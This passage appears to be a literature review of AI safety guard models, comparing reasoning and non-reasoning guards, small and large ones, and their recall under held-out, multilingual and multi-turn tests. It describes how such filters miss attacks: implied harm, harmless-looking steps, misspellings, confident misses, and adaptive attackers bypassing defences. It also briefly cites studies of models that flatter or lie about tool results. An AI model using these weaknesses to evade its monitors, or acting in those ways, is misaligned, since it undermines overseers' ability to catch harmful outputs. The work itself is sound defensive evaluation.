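To estimate ε, Na had the guard write its reasoning several times for the same input and took a majority vote. The final verdict changed on 5.08% of inputs. Na also trained a probe on the decoder's activations at the verdict and applied it to activations earlier in the reasoning. The probe's confidence that the input was harmful was about 0.67 both near the start and at the end.

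*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) later repeated the re-sampling on a version of GuardReasoner that also reads images. Pairs of reasoning chains led to different verdicts on 2.5% of text inputs and 7.8% of images, and longer chains were no more accurate than shorter ones.

But re-sampling doesn't measure ε, because it compares verdicts after two different chains of reasoning, whereas ε concerns the verdict before and after one chain. If every chain contained the same useful step, the verdicts would agree even though they depended on the reasoning. Even an ε of 5% would leave room for a real improvement, since the best guards in these comparisons are only a point or two apart.

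Na's third piece of evidence is that a single linear direction separates harmful from harmless inputs with an AUROC of 0.926. Na measured this in LeanGuard's activations, not a reasoning guard's, and had trained LeanGuard to make this separation with a linear output layer, so the result is unsurprising. It does show that one forward pass can distinguish most harmful inputs from harmless ones on these tests.

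There is also evidence that reasoning can change a verdict. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, interrupted a model after each token of its reasoning and recorded the verdict it would have given at that point. In one example, the probability it assigned to "unsafe" for a harmless prompt rose from 9% to 99% as the reasoning went on. The average probability across all false alarms also rose steadily, including in a model fine-tuned on GuardReasoner's data. Some of that average rise is an artefact, because a false alarm by definition ends with a high score, wherever it began. But the example alone shows that the verdict isn't always fixed before the reasoning starts, and that reasoning can turn a correct verdict into a wrong one.

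The tie between 81.35 and 81.42 is therefore much better evidence than the re-sampling or the probe. GuardReasoner's training may also explain why its reasoning contributes so little. GPT-4o had the correct label when it wrote the reasoning, so the guard was trained on justifications of known answers. A model trained to find answers by reasoning might use the reasoning differently. Na didn't test such models or guards that use tools to look things up.

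### Recall at a strict false-positive rate

Reasoning guards do much worse when an operator can tolerate only a very few false alarms. At a 1% false-positive rate, the encoder LeanGuard caught 44.8% of harmful items, while the reasoning guard caught 10.1%.

The cause seems to be overconfidence. After writing an argument for its verdict, a reasoning guard gives that verdict a nearly certain score, whether or not the verdict is right. In Na's later paper, 99.8% of the image-reading guard's scores were practically 0 or 1. An operator normally cuts false alarms by raising the threshold, but that doesn't work if the false alarms score as high as the correct detections.

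Na's comparison can't show that reasoning is responsible, because the two guards also differ in architecture. Chegini and colleagues tested this more directly by fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama on GuardReasoner's data and running it with and without reasoning. At a 1% false-positive rate, the model caught 40.0% of harmful items without reasoning and 13.8% with it, averaged over nine test sets. With reasoning and the usual threshold of 0.5, it caught 76.9% but also flagged 15.3% of harmless items.

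Unlike Na, Chegini and colleagues found that reasoning raised accuracy at the default threshold. The studies may disagree because Na trained a separate model for each condition, while Chegini and colleagues switched reasoning on and off when running the model. A model that has learned to reason first may do worse when made to answer immediately. Consistent with this, fine-tuning lowered their model's accuracy by 3.1 points when reasoning was off.

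Using the scores better can recover some of the lost recall. When Chegini and colleagues prompted QwQ, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain, its recall on ToxicChat at a 1% false-positive rate rose from 21.5% to 40.1%. Running a model with and without reasoning and averaging the two scores also worked well in their tests on detecting made-up answers, but it takes more compute than either method alone.

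When an operator can accept only one false alarm per hundred harmless texts, LeanGuard still misses 55% of harmful ones. The 8-billion-parameter Llama without reasoning misses 60%, though the two studies' tests may not match exactly.

### Noisy training labels

Na also claims that a heavier reasoning guard is no more robust to mistakes in the training labels. To test this, Na flipped some of the labels at random and retrained LeanGuard. LeanGuard scored 83.04 in the single run used for this test, and its score fell to 82.16 with 10% of labels flipped, 81.54 with 20% and 80.56 with 30%. The score of T5 without reasoning fell almost twice as much, from 80.02 to 75.43.

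So LeanGuard tolerates random label errors well. But Na never trained a reasoning guard on the corrupted labels, and the comparison with T5 doesn't measure the effect of reasoning. Random errors are also easier to tolerate than systematic ones, because they tend to cancel out. If labellers consistently misjudge some type of request, a guard will probably learn the mistake.

### How much computation does reasoning cost?

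Suppose a reasoning guard with θ parameters writes T tokens of reasoning before its verdict, and an encoder has φ parameters. The encoder needs one forward pass and the reasoning guard needs T + 1. If the cost of a pass is proportional to the number of parameters, the ratio of the two costs is roughly:

(T + 1) × θ/φ

For Na's models, θ/φ is 1.24 billion divided by 0.395 billion, or about 3.1. With 100 tokens of reasoning, the overall ratio is 101 × 3.1, or a little over 300. Na more cautiously puts the saving at about a hundredfold.

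The formula assumes that the decoder reprocesses the whole input for every token it writes. In practice, decoders store their earlier computations, so each new token adds only the work for that token. Counting the tokens that each model processes gives a better estimate. For an input of n tokens, the ratio is then:

θ/φ × (n + T)/n

With 200 input tokens and 100 tokens of reasoning, the estimated speedup is 3.1 × 1.5, or about 5. In the later paper, Na gives a similar formula and acknowledges that storing earlier computations makes the real speedup smaller.

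Reasoning delays the decision because a decoder has to write its tokens one after another. The user waits for T + 1 steps instead of one, however little computation each step takes.

Measured times vary as widely as these estimates suggest. Liu and colleagues timed their 1-billion-parameter models on an H100 graphics card, using software that speeds up text generation. The version without reasoning wrote 19 tokens per query and took 8.4 milliseconds, while GuardReasoner wrote 254 tokens and took 26.6 milliseconds, about three times as long. Na measured a median of 68 milliseconds for a 2-billion-parameter guard without reasoning and 10.12 seconds for a 3-billion-parameter reasoning guard, about 150 times as long. Na's reasoning guard wrote only about 24 tokens a second, which suggests that better software would narrow the gap considerably.

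A fast guard can also check a reply while the chatbot is still writing it. Na's 2-billion-parameter guard, ResponseGuard, rereads the reply after each sentence and stops it if the score is too high. It interrupted 95.0% of harmful replies before they finished, but at a similar threshold it also interrupted 28.5% of harmless ones. Few services could accept that many interruptions, so the threshold would have to be much higher, and the guard would then catch fewer harmful replies.

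### Where reasoning guards still win

Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien ran a similar comparison at Nvidia in *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025), using an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on WildGuardMix. On standard tests, the version with reasoning had an average F1 of 84.1, and the version without had 83.2. The gap was larger under custom policies written by an operator, where the scores were 87.8 and 84.5.

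They also trained one model with reasoning in half of its examples. With reasoning switched off, this model scored 84.7 on the standard tests, higher than the model trained without any reasoning. Reasoning text may therefore help more in training than when the guard writes it for every request. Na's experiment didn't test this, because the versions without reasoning were trained only on labels.

Short reasoning worked about as well as long reasoning on standard tests. A version that wrote one sentence of about 15 tokens scored 84.1, the same as one that wrote about 300 tokens. The single sentence added 35% to the running time, while the full reasoning added 171%. But under custom policies, the one-sentence version lost most of the advantage of reasoning.

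Images are another exception. On requests, some of which were images, the 3-billion-parameter reasoning guard in Na's later paper averaged 78.71, against 75.91 for ResponseGuard. On text alone the gap was only about 1 point. Na attributes the rest to the component that turns images into numbers, which neither guard's developers retrained, but that would explain the difference only if the reasoning guard started with a better component. On replies, ResponseGuard was slightly ahead, at 77.31 against 76.56.

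ResponseGuard is a mid-sized guard, so its results are weak evidence about small ones. Na also trained a 500-million-parameter guard without reasoning, which trailed the reasoning guard by 1.2 points on text replies and by 4.4 on text requests. Requests may be harder because the guard has to infer what the user intends, whereas a harmful reply usually contains the harm in plain words. Na suggests that reasoning is most likely to help when the intent of a request is ambiguous.

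Other researchers are trying to keep the extra computation without having the guard write out its reasoning. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026) starts with a guard that writes its reasoning and replaces one written step at a time with internal activations, until only six hidden steps remain. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) presents a guard of this kind that beat its teacher model, which writes its reasoning, in two of three comparisons on familiar data and four of six on unfamiliar data. These results are further evidence that a guard doesn't need to write its reasoning, but they don't show that the hidden steps help, because a guard with no reasoning at all might have done equally well.

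### Unnecessary reasoning or easy tests?

Na writes that the tie could mean either that moderation doesn't need reasoning or that the current tests are too easy for reasoning to help. The custom-policy results suggest that each explanation is true of different requests.

There is good evidence that the standard tests leave out hard cases. LeanGuard scored 81.43 with only a quarter of the training data, so most of what these tests measure is easy to learn. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) tested guards on robot instructions that varied in how openly they stated a harmful purpose. The guards flagged 92% to 98% of the openly harmful instructions. When the harm was only implied, most guards flagged 2% or less, although human annotators recognised the harmful intent in 82% of the least explicit instructions.

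*AgentHazard* (2026) tests guards on tasks whose steps look harmless individually but cause harm together. Even with all the steps in view, the best guard flagged only 27% of the tasks. Three versions of Qwen3Guard, with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters, flagged between 15% and 17%, which the paper attributes to their training data rather than their size.

Reasoning might help with cases like these, since seeing the harm requires connecting several facts. But the robot study found that probes on the underlying language models could separate harmful from harmless instructions almost perfectly. Those models apparently represented the implied harm without generating any written reasoning, so a guard that misses it may need better training more than written reasoning. To settle this, someone would have to repeat Na's comparison on cases of this kind, training the same model with and without reasoning.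 Na's tests use mostly short texts, and the only direct follow-up so far seems to be Na's own.

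## What happens when inputs differ from the training data?

Guard models of every size tend to catch fewer harmful prompts when the prompts come from sources not represented in their training data. Classifiers that only count words can decline the most. It is less clear whether neural guards with a few hundred million parameters decline more than those with several billion, but the best-controlled evidence favours the larger guards.

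### Why a random split flatters a classifier

Developers often pool prompts from several public datasets, shuffle them, train a classifier on most of them and test it on the rest. Every dataset then appears in both the training and test data. Many of these datasets contain only harmful or only harmless prompts, so the classifier can get the label right just by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. If all the e-mails in the training data are harmless, for example, it can learn to pass anything formatted like an e-mail.

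Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured the effect on 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. The classifiers were probes on larger models' activations, but the same flaw can affect tests of stand-alone guards. The remedy is to hold out whole datasets:

1. Set one dataset aside.
2. Train the classifier on all the others.
3. Test it on the dataset that was set aside.
4. Repeat until every dataset has served as the test, then pool the results.

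A probe on an 8-billion-parameter Llama had an AUROC of 0.996 when the data was split randomly into training and test sets, but 0.912 on datasets held out of training. Its chance of ranking a harmless prompt above a harmful one therefore rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Across probes on four models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, AUROC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points. Pooling scores across datasets may exaggerate the drop, because each dataset's scores come from a different classifier and may not share a scale. But accuracy on individual datasets also fell, by 1 to 25 points.

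Fomin then trained a classifier to identify the dataset each prompt came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time. Several standard techniques for discouraging such shortcuts did not close the gap.

*CorrectGuard* (2026), which presents a method for estimating when a guard's verdict is wrong, also holds out whole datasets, on the grounds that this better reflects the move from offline tests to real traffic. A review, *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), warns that random splits can give optimistic estimates but says the right split depends on the purpose. A random split is still a reasonable guide to traffic that resembles the training data. Neither kind of split involves an adaptive attacker, who can get past filters of every size. Fomin cites work by Nasr and colleagues (2025) that bypassed twelve recent defences.

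A detector's score can also drop on a new source for reasons other than a shortcut. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that a 184-million-parameter detector from the company ProtectAI had a perfect F1 on a test that overlaps with public data, but an F1 of zero on 200 prompts from another benchmark, JailbreakBench. The paper attributes this to memorisation, but the detector may have failed because it faced a different task. ProtectAI built it to find prompt injections, while JailbreakBench's harmful prompts are mostly plain requests, such as one for a defamatory article about a politician.

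### GuardChain's three tests

The same problem affects the most detailed comparison of very cheap classifiers with neural ones. Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, asked whether classifiers that run on ordinary processors can do the work of models that need graphics cards. They trained these classifiers to detect jailbreaks:

- Five word-frequency classifiers, which turn a prompt into as many as 20,000 numbers. Most of the numbers record how often a word or word fragment occurs, with extra weight for those that are rare elsewhere. Eight more record features such as length and the share of punctuation. LightGBM, the best of the five on familiar prompts, combines many small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones.
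- Mamba, a neural model with 130 million parameters that reads a prompt in order and updates a running summary at each token.
- Two transformers, the usual design for language models: DeBERTa-v3, an encoder with about 0.18 billion parameters, and Gemma 2, a decoder with 2 billion.

The largest of these has only 2 billion parameters, so the main comparison doesn't include a large guard.

The prompts came from nine public sources. For the familiar test, Majhi and colleagues combined all nine and split the prompts at random. For the held-out test, they trained on four sources and tested on the other five. For the altered-spelling test, they added random misspellings, character substitutions and invisible characters to the familiar prompts.

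The table shows the F1 score on each test. For the held-out test, it also shows recall and the number of false alarms on the 100 harmless prompts. Some of these figures are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Classifier | F1, familiar | F1, altered spelling | F1, held-out | Recall, held-out | False alarms, held-out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Support vector machine (words) | 0.964 | 0.910 | 0.424 | 27.0% | 7 |
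| LightGBM | 0.968 | 0.948 | 0.412 | 26.0% | 3 |
| Random forest | 0.960 | 0.939 | 0.114 | 6.0% | 0 |
| Mamba, 0.13 billion | 0.960 | 0.927 | 0.981 | 97.5% | 42 |
| DeBERTa-v3, 0.18 billion | 0.963 | 0.684 | 0.645 | 47.9% | about 19 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 0.974 | 0.687 | 0.795 | 66.5% | about 21 |
| Flagging everything | 0.697 | 0.697 | 0.985 | 100% | 100 |

On familiar prompts, LightGBM came within a point of Gemma at about a fifth of the estimated running cost. The gap was wider on hate speech, where Gemma scored 0.915 and LightGBM 0.872, although both had also been trained on that task.

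### What the held-out scores mean

All the word-frequency classifiers had F1 scores below 0.43 on the held-out test, but F1 is a poor guide because 3,196 of the 3,296 prompts are harmful. Flagging every prompt would give perfect recall and 97% precision, and the resulting F1 of 0.985 is higher than any classifier's score in the table. Flagging prompts by coin toss would score about 0.66, which is higher than DeBERTa's score.

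With so few harmless prompts, almost anything a classifier flags is harmful, so precision is nearly always close to 1 and F1 mostly reflects recall. A classifier with 28% recall and near-perfect precision has an F1 of about 2 × 0.28/1.28, or 0.44. The low scores therefore mean that the word-frequency classifiers missed at least about 72% of the attacks, not that their verdicts were random.

The classifiers also differ in how readily they flag prompts as attacks. Gemma caught far more attacks than LightGBM but raised about seven times as many false alarms, and Mamba wrongly flagged 42 of the 100 harmless prompts. A fair comparison would hold all the classifiers to the same false-positive rate, but this test is too small for that because a 1% rate would allow only one false alarm.

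The held-out prompts differ from the training prompts in kind as well as source. The names or descriptions of three of the four training sources suggest jailbreaks, which typically use role-play or other framing to disguise a request. The five held-out sources consist largely of plain harmful requests, such as an AdvBench prompt that openly asks how to obtain and use firearms illegally. A classifier that has learned to detect the framing has little basis for flagging a request without it.

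Results from existing guards fit this explanation. WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter model built to recognise harmful requests, caught 82.7% of the held-out attacks but also flagged about 40 of the 100 harmless prompts. ProtectAI's injection detector scored 0.004. The held-out test therefore shows that a jailbreak detector can't replace a general guard, but it is weaker evidence about whether a word-frequency classifier would recognise new jailbreaks.

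Majhi and colleagues report that the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 scored an F1 of zero on all three tests. They argue that jailbreak wording falls outside its categories of harm, but that can't explain a zero on plain harmful requests, which Llama Guard is designed to detect. A fault in the test set-up seems more likely.

### Had Mamba seen the held-out sources?

Mamba may have trained on the held-out sources, so its 97.5% recall doesn't prove that a small neural model can handle unfamiliar attacks. Majhi and colleagues say that Mamba captures the intent behind a prompt, while the word-frequency classifiers capture only the wording.

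All three tests used a single trained version of Mamba, and its high score on the familiar test suggests that it learned from the shuffled mixture of all nine sources. A 70% random sample of that mixture should contain roughly 70% of the prompts in the held-out test. Every other model gets a much higher held-out score after training on the mixture. Gemma's rose from 0.795 to 0.997, and DeBERTa's from 0.645 to 0.969. Even LightGBM scored 0.991 in a supplementary experiment where it seems to have had the same training, compared with 0.412 in the main results.

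If Mamba was trained on the mixture, its score shows only how well it performs on sources it has already seen. Checking whether the score holds when those sources are new to the model would require retraining it on the four training sources alone.

Specialising in jailbreaks also made Mamba worse at other tasks. Its F1 on toxic comments fell from 0.628 after a first phase of general safety training to 0.301 after a second phase on jailbreaks. An operator who retrains a small guard model on each new kind of attack would need to keep testing it on the old kinds.

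### Altered spelling

On prompts with altered spelling, LightGBM, the cheaper model, outscored Gemma by 26 points (0.948 to 0.687). A plausible reason is that many short fragments of a word survive a misspelling, so a classifier that counts fragments can still use them, whereas a transformer receives an unusual sequence of tokens.

But LightGBM's lead may instead come from its training data. In two supplementary experiments on the same altered prompts, it scored only about 0.35. It had most likely trained on altered text for the main result and on clean text for the supplementary experiments. The altered dataset has its own training portion, and the researchers chose a separate threshold for LightGBM on that dataset. However, they also say that models in this test trained on clean text, which would fit Gemma's 0.687 and LightGBM's 0.35 but not LightGBM's 0.948.

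If Gemma was trained only on clean text, it should be compared with LightGBM trained the same way, and Gemma scores much higher (0.687 against about 0.35). If both were trained on altered text, LightGBM's lead is real. The published details don't show which is the case. Either way, a cheap classifier seems to handle altered spelling once it has been trained on examples of it.

### Confident misses

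Majhi and colleagues combined the classifiers into a staged system called GuardChain. It handles a prompt as follows:

1. A filter looks for fixed patterns typical of prompt injection and blocks what it recognises.
2. LightGBM gives each remaining prompt a score between 0 and 1. The system blocks those above 0.65 and passes those below 0.35.
3. Prompts between 0.35 and 0.65 go to Mamba, which makes the final decision.

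This design relies on LightGBM assigning low confidence to the prompts it would misclassify. On the held-out test, it often assigned them high confidence. Words that never appeared in the training data have no effect on a word-frequency score, so the score depends on the remaining words, which are mostly ordinary. An unfamiliar attack can therefore look harmless, and the system lets it through without sending it to Mamba. Majhi and colleagues call this "confident miscalibration".

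The researchers say that 2,307 of the 3,196 attacks, or 72%, passed without reaching Mamba. That figure is too high because it counts every attack that the first two stages missed when they worked alone, including those with scores close to 0.5. Adding Mamba caught 397 more attacks, so those must have reached it. At most 1,910 attacks, or 60%, passed without reaching it.

Calling any score below 0.35 "confident" is also too generous. When the researchers sent Mamba only prompts scoring between 0.45 and 0.55, the system's F1 was 0.478. Widening the band to 0.35–0.65 raised F1 to 0.573, so some of the misses were just outside the narrower band.

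The problem remains serious after these corrections. The system sent 20% of the held-out prompts to Mamba, but this raised F1 only from 0.435 to 0.573 and recall, the share of attacks caught, from 28% to 40%. The weak point was the choice of which prompts to send, since Mamba alone would have caught 97.5% of the attacks, though with many more false alarms and perhaps with the benefit of having seen the sources.

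GuardChain also did worse than its second stage, LightGBM, on prompts similar to its training data, scoring 0.911 against 0.968 for LightGBM alone. The pattern filter probably caused the drop, because it classified 18% of the prompts before they could reach LightGBM. Only 1.9% of prompts reached Mamba, too few to make up the difference.

Classifiers that do more than count words can also miss attacks confidently. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) describes a light classifier that works on embeddings, the numbers a pretrained model uses to represent a text's meaning. In tests on three kinds of attack that differ from its training data, it caught every example of two kinds and none of the 60 examples of the third, which had an average score of 0.05. Lowering the threshold from 0.25 to 0.03 caught all 60, but a threshold that low will usually block more harmless prompts too. An operator would also have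 to know about the attack to choose that threshold.

### Ten guards on new prompts

The tests described so far used classifiers that the researchers trained themselves. Young's *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* tested ten guards that companies had already released, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard was the most accurate overall, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. The margin of error on the new prompts is about 8 points either way, so chance can't explain the drop.

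The mix of prompts explains part of the drop, however. The public group has 800 harmful prompts and 500 harmless ones, while the new group has 135 harmful and 10 harmless. A guard that let every prompt through would score 38% on the public group and 7% on the new one, a drop of about 32 points, even though its behaviour was the same.

The table shows estimated recall in each group for the nine guards for which Young gives separate results. The estimates are based on the published totals and assume that a guard handles harmless prompts equally well in both groups. Because only ten of the new prompts are harmless, an error in that assumption would shift recall on the new prompts by at most 7 points.

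| Guard | Parameters | Drop in accuracy (points) | Recall, public (estimate) | Recall, new (estimate) | Errors on harmless prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard 3 | 1 billion | 9.9 | 59% | 50% | 36% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 26.2 | 22% | 19% | 3% |
| ShieldGemma | 2 billion | 38.6 | 49% | 23% | 6% |
| ShieldGemma | 9 billion | 27.8 | 33% | 25% | 4% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 | 5 billion | 6.5 | 50% | 48% | 34% |
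| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 8 billion | 37.9 | 83% | 44% | 12% |
| Nemotron Safety | 8 billion | 40.6 | 49% | 19% | 10% |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 45.6 | 85% | 38% | 8% |
| Qwen3Guard | 8 billion | 57.2 | 91% | 30% | 9% |

Under this check, Qwen3Guard's estimated recall still falls from 91% to 30%. WildGuard and the 8-billion-parameter Granite Guardian also lose around half of their recall. But the 26-point drop for the larger Llama Guard almost disappears, and that model caught few harmful prompts in either group.

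Some of the new prompts are also debatable. Young wanted guards to refuse nearly all of them, and the published examples include a question about which household chemicals not to mix and a customer's plea for a late refund after a death in the family. A general guard that allows these may be following its own policy correctly. Young acknowledges writing prompts in styles that seemed likely to succeed, so the new group isn't a neutral sample of future attacks.

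Two guards, Nemotron Safety and the 5-billion-parameter Granite Guardian, answered the prompt instead of judging it in 13.6% and 11.1% of their responses, respectively. Some of these answers contained the harmful material that the guard should have blocked. Both guards can fail this way because they are decoders, which can write any text, unlike small encoders.

### Do smaller guards overfit less?

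The conjecture that smaller guards overfit less comes from Young's results. The three most accurate guards overall had 7 or 8 billion parameters, but in two families the smaller version was more accurate. ShieldGemma's accuracy was 62.4% with 2 billion parameters and 54.7% with 9 billion, while Llama Guard 3's was 59.9% with 1 billion and 48.4% with 8 billion. The 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard, the smallest guard in the study, also had the highest accuracy on the new prompts, at 51.0%.

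This only weakly supports the hypothesis. The smaller Llama Guard wrongly flagged 36% of harmless prompts, compared with 3% for the larger one, so it may have caught more attacks only because it flags prompts more readily. The ShieldGemma gap of about 8 points is smaller than the effect of rewording the instructions. When Young tried seven instruction templates on the 2-billion-parameter version, its accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%.

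Estimated recall also fell more for the smaller model in each family when the prompts were new rather than public. The smaller ShieldGemma lost about 26 points and the larger one about 9, while the smaller Llama Guard lost about 9 points and the larger one about 3. These estimates therefore don't show the pattern that the hypothesis was meant to explain. They don't show that large guards are robust either, because the two larger models had little recall to lose. The smallest guard in the study has 1 billion parameters, so none of this directly concerns guards that are small in the sense used here.

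A better test would give guards of different sizes the same training data, then test them on kinds of failure missing from it. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. They trained their own guards on 85,164 conversations that excluded certain kinds of failure. They then tested the guards on seven excluded kinds, including jailbreaks, extreme flattery, insecure code and lies about whether a software tool had worked. They set the threshold so that few familiar, safe conversations would trigger an alarm.

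Larger guards did better on these unseen failures, contrary to the overfitting hypothesis. Feng and colleagues also added detectors that check whether a conversation resembles the training data, regardless of whether it looks harmful. One measures how unlikely the text is according to a language model, and another measures how far the model's activations lie from those for familiar text. Together they raised average recall from 39% to 45%, a bigger gain than came from using a guard with 20 times as many parameters.

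Such a detector could address the confident misses in GuardChain, because it can flag an unfamiliar prompt even when the guard's own score is low. But the gain is modest, and more than half of the unseen failures still got through. The detectors can also raise false alarms, because a harmless conversation in a language missing from the training data would be just as unfamiliar as a new attack. Feng and colleagues included 500 harmless conversations in Swahili to measure these false alarms, and they suggest that developers add such cases to the training data as they turn up.

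## Which safety tasks still favour larger models?

Larger guard models clearly outperform small ones in languages other than English and on some policies that operators write themselves. The best small guards roughly match larger ones on English prompts and usually come close on English replies. Researchers have hardly tested small guards on long conversations or on requests whose harm only an expert would recognise.

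*GLiNER Guard* (Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) tests a family of encoders of the same name, separate from Fastino's GLiGuard, on prompts, replies and multilingual text in one comparison. The family has three versions, trained on 467,273 examples. Two compact versions have 145 and 147 million parameters. The largest, Omni, has 209 million and starts from a general-purpose encoder called GLiNER2. All three also find personal data, such as names and addresses, in the same forward pass.

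The table shows F1 scores from that comparison. PolyGuard is the multilingual test, and it shares its name with a family of guards.

| Guard | Parameters | Prompts, Aegis 2.0 | Prompts, StrongReject | Prompts, PolyGuard | Replies, Aegis 2.0 | Replies, PolyGuard | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLiNER Guard, compact | 0.147 billion | 80.2 | 98.5 | 66.2 | 75.7 | 48.5 | 73.8 |
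| GLiNER Guard Omni | 0.209 billion | 79.8 | 99.7 | 71.7 | 74.6 | 58.9 | 76.9 |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 81.5 | 99.5 | 74.7 | 82.7 | 66.1 | 80.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 77.2 | 98.5 | 68.5 | 66.1 | 66.3 | 75.3 |
| Nvidia's NemotronGuard | 8 billion | 86.3 | 99.5 | 57.5 | 85.4 | 64.4 | 78.6 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 8 billion | 86.4 | 100.0 | 85.8 | 80.4 | 79.2 | 86.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20 billion | 82.2 | 99.2 | 82.9 | 77.5 | 74.8 | 83.3 |

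Omni averages 76.9 across three tests of prompts and two of replies, which is higher than Llama Guard 3 but 9.5 points below YuFeng-XGuard. It trails YuFeng-XGuard by 7 points on prompts (83.7 against 90.7) and by 13 on replies, where most of the gap comes from the multilingual test.

Minko and colleagues also rank the guards by average F1 divided by the logarithm of the parameter count, and their own models come first. That ratio doesn't correspond to cost or latency, so the ranking is of little use to operators.

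### Harmful replies

To judge a reply, a guard model has to find harmful content anywhere in a text that may be several pages long. It also has to distinguish actual help with a harmful request from a refusal or a warning.

On the Aegis 2.0 replies, the best version of GLiNER Guard scores 75.7 and Nvidia's guard scores 85.4. Nvidia's guard may benefit from coming from the same project as the test, although Minko and colleagues also trained GLiNER Guard on Aegis 2.0. The gap between GLiNER Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard is less than 2 points.

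GLiNER Guard's deficit probably isn't typical of small guards. GLiGuard trailed the best large guard by only 1.4 points across four sets of replies. In *UniGuard*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) measured 83.4 on Aegis 2.0 replies for the smallest Qwen3Guard, a decoder with 0.6 billion parameters. That is 2 points below Nvidia's guard, although scores from separate studies are only roughly comparable.

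Input length may explain part of GLiNER Guard's weakness. Its developers trained it on inputs of at most 384 tokens, roughly 300 English words, and acknowledge that this limit makes it less reliable on long inputs. In the 147-million-parameter version, the list of labels also counts toward the limit.

Replies aren't always harder than prompts for small guards. Na's smallest guard trailed the reasoning model it was compared with by less on text replies than on text prompts. But GLiGuard's large deficit on XSTest shows that the gap depends heavily on the test.

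### Languages other than English

A multilingual guard must recognise the same harm in languages for which it may have seen few or no labelled examples. On PolyGuard, Omni trails YuFeng-XGuard by 14 points on prompts and 20 on replies, the largest gaps in the comparison.

It's unclear how much of this is due to size. GLiNER Guard's encoders are multilingual, but its safety training data is mostly English and Russian. Some much larger guards do worse. The 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4 scores below Omni on both the multilingual prompts (62.4) and the replies (54.7).

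Comparing small and large models from one family, trained on the same languages, would help settle this. YuFeng-XGuard and the PolyGuard guard model both come in small versions, but Minko and colleagues tested neither. Wu and colleagues tested both, but their results don't isolate performance in other languages.

Some indirect evidence suggests that size matters more in languages with less training data. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports how both sizes of the guard scored on translated exam questions. At the highest reasoning setting, the 120-billion-parameter version outscored the 20-billion-parameter one by 3.4 points in Spanish, 7.6 in Yoruba and 9.2 in Swahili. OpenAI cautions that this measures performance as a chatbot, not as a classifier. Both models are also far larger than any small guard.

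### Long and multi-turn conversations

In a long conversation, each message may look harmless even though the messages together build towards a harmful result. To detect this, a guard model needs a context window long enough to hold all the turns, and it has to connect them.

*Defensive M2S* (Kim, 2026) tests three guards with 8 billion parameters, all fine-tuned on the same 779 conversations, on 2,037 multi-turn jailbreak samples. When given full conversations of about 3,100 tokens, Nvidia's guard caught 99.0% of the attacks, Llama Guard 75.1% and Qwen3Guard 54.9%. Guards of the same size can differ by 44 points in recall. The figures don't show how many harmless conversations each guard would flag.

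Kim then removed the chatbot's replies and gave each guard only a list of the user's messages, which cut the input to about 175 tokens. Qwen3Guard's recall rose to 93.8% when the messages were marked with hyphens but fell to 33.6% when they were numbered. Llama Guard's recall was below 25% in both formats. Recall shouldn't depend so much on punctuation if a guard is judging the content of the conversations, so the 93.8% may not carry over to other data.

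The test did not include a small guard. A full conversation of this length is about eight times GLiNER Guard's limit, but the compressed version would fit. An operator could try the compressed version with a small encoder, but the guard could not check the chatbot's replies because they would have been discarded.

The closest test of a small guard used records of what AI agents did over many steps. Pham and colleagues took 1,000 safety cases and presented each in several forms, including a single prompt, a conversation and an agent's record. They trained the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard to treat different forms of the same case alike, and called the result UniGuard. The training raised the model's F1 on a benchmark of agent records from 9.8 to 66.4, compared with 66.5 for GPT-5.2 and 71.1 for a specialised guard with 4 billion parameters.

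These scores are less impressive than they look, because flagging every record would give an F1 of 66.7 if half the records were unsafe. The effect of size is clearer, since the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard did no better than the small one before the new training, and Pham and colleagues found only small gains from applying their method to models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

### How a guard reads a written policy

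Operators often need rules that no public dataset covers. A gaming forum, for example, may want to remove posts about cheating in the game. OpenAI designed gpt-oss-safeguard for such cases. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes how an operator uses it:

1. The operator writes a policy in ordinary language and submits it together with the text to judge.
2. The model reads both and writes out its reasoning about how the policy applies.
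3. It gives a conclusion about where the text falls under the policy.
4. The operator can read the reasoning, revise the policy and run the model again without retraining it.

A classifier with fixed labels can't take a written policy as input. Its developers label thousands of examples according to a policy, and the classifier learns what the examples in each class have in common. If the operator then adds a rule against cheating, the classifier has no output for that rule. Adding the rule, or moving the boundary of an existing category, requires new labelled examples and retraining.

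Extra parameters don't make up for a model's inability to take a custom policy as input. Sreedhar and colleagues found that WildGuard, which has 7 billion parameters but no such input, did much worse on custom policies than on standard tests.

Applying a written policy is difficult because, according to *LPG* (2026), a guard has to read a potentially long document, find the clauses that apply and base its verdict on them. OpenAI gave gpt-oss-safeguard several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it was right under all of them. The 120-billion-parameter version scored 46.3% and the 20-billion-parameter version scored 43.6%.

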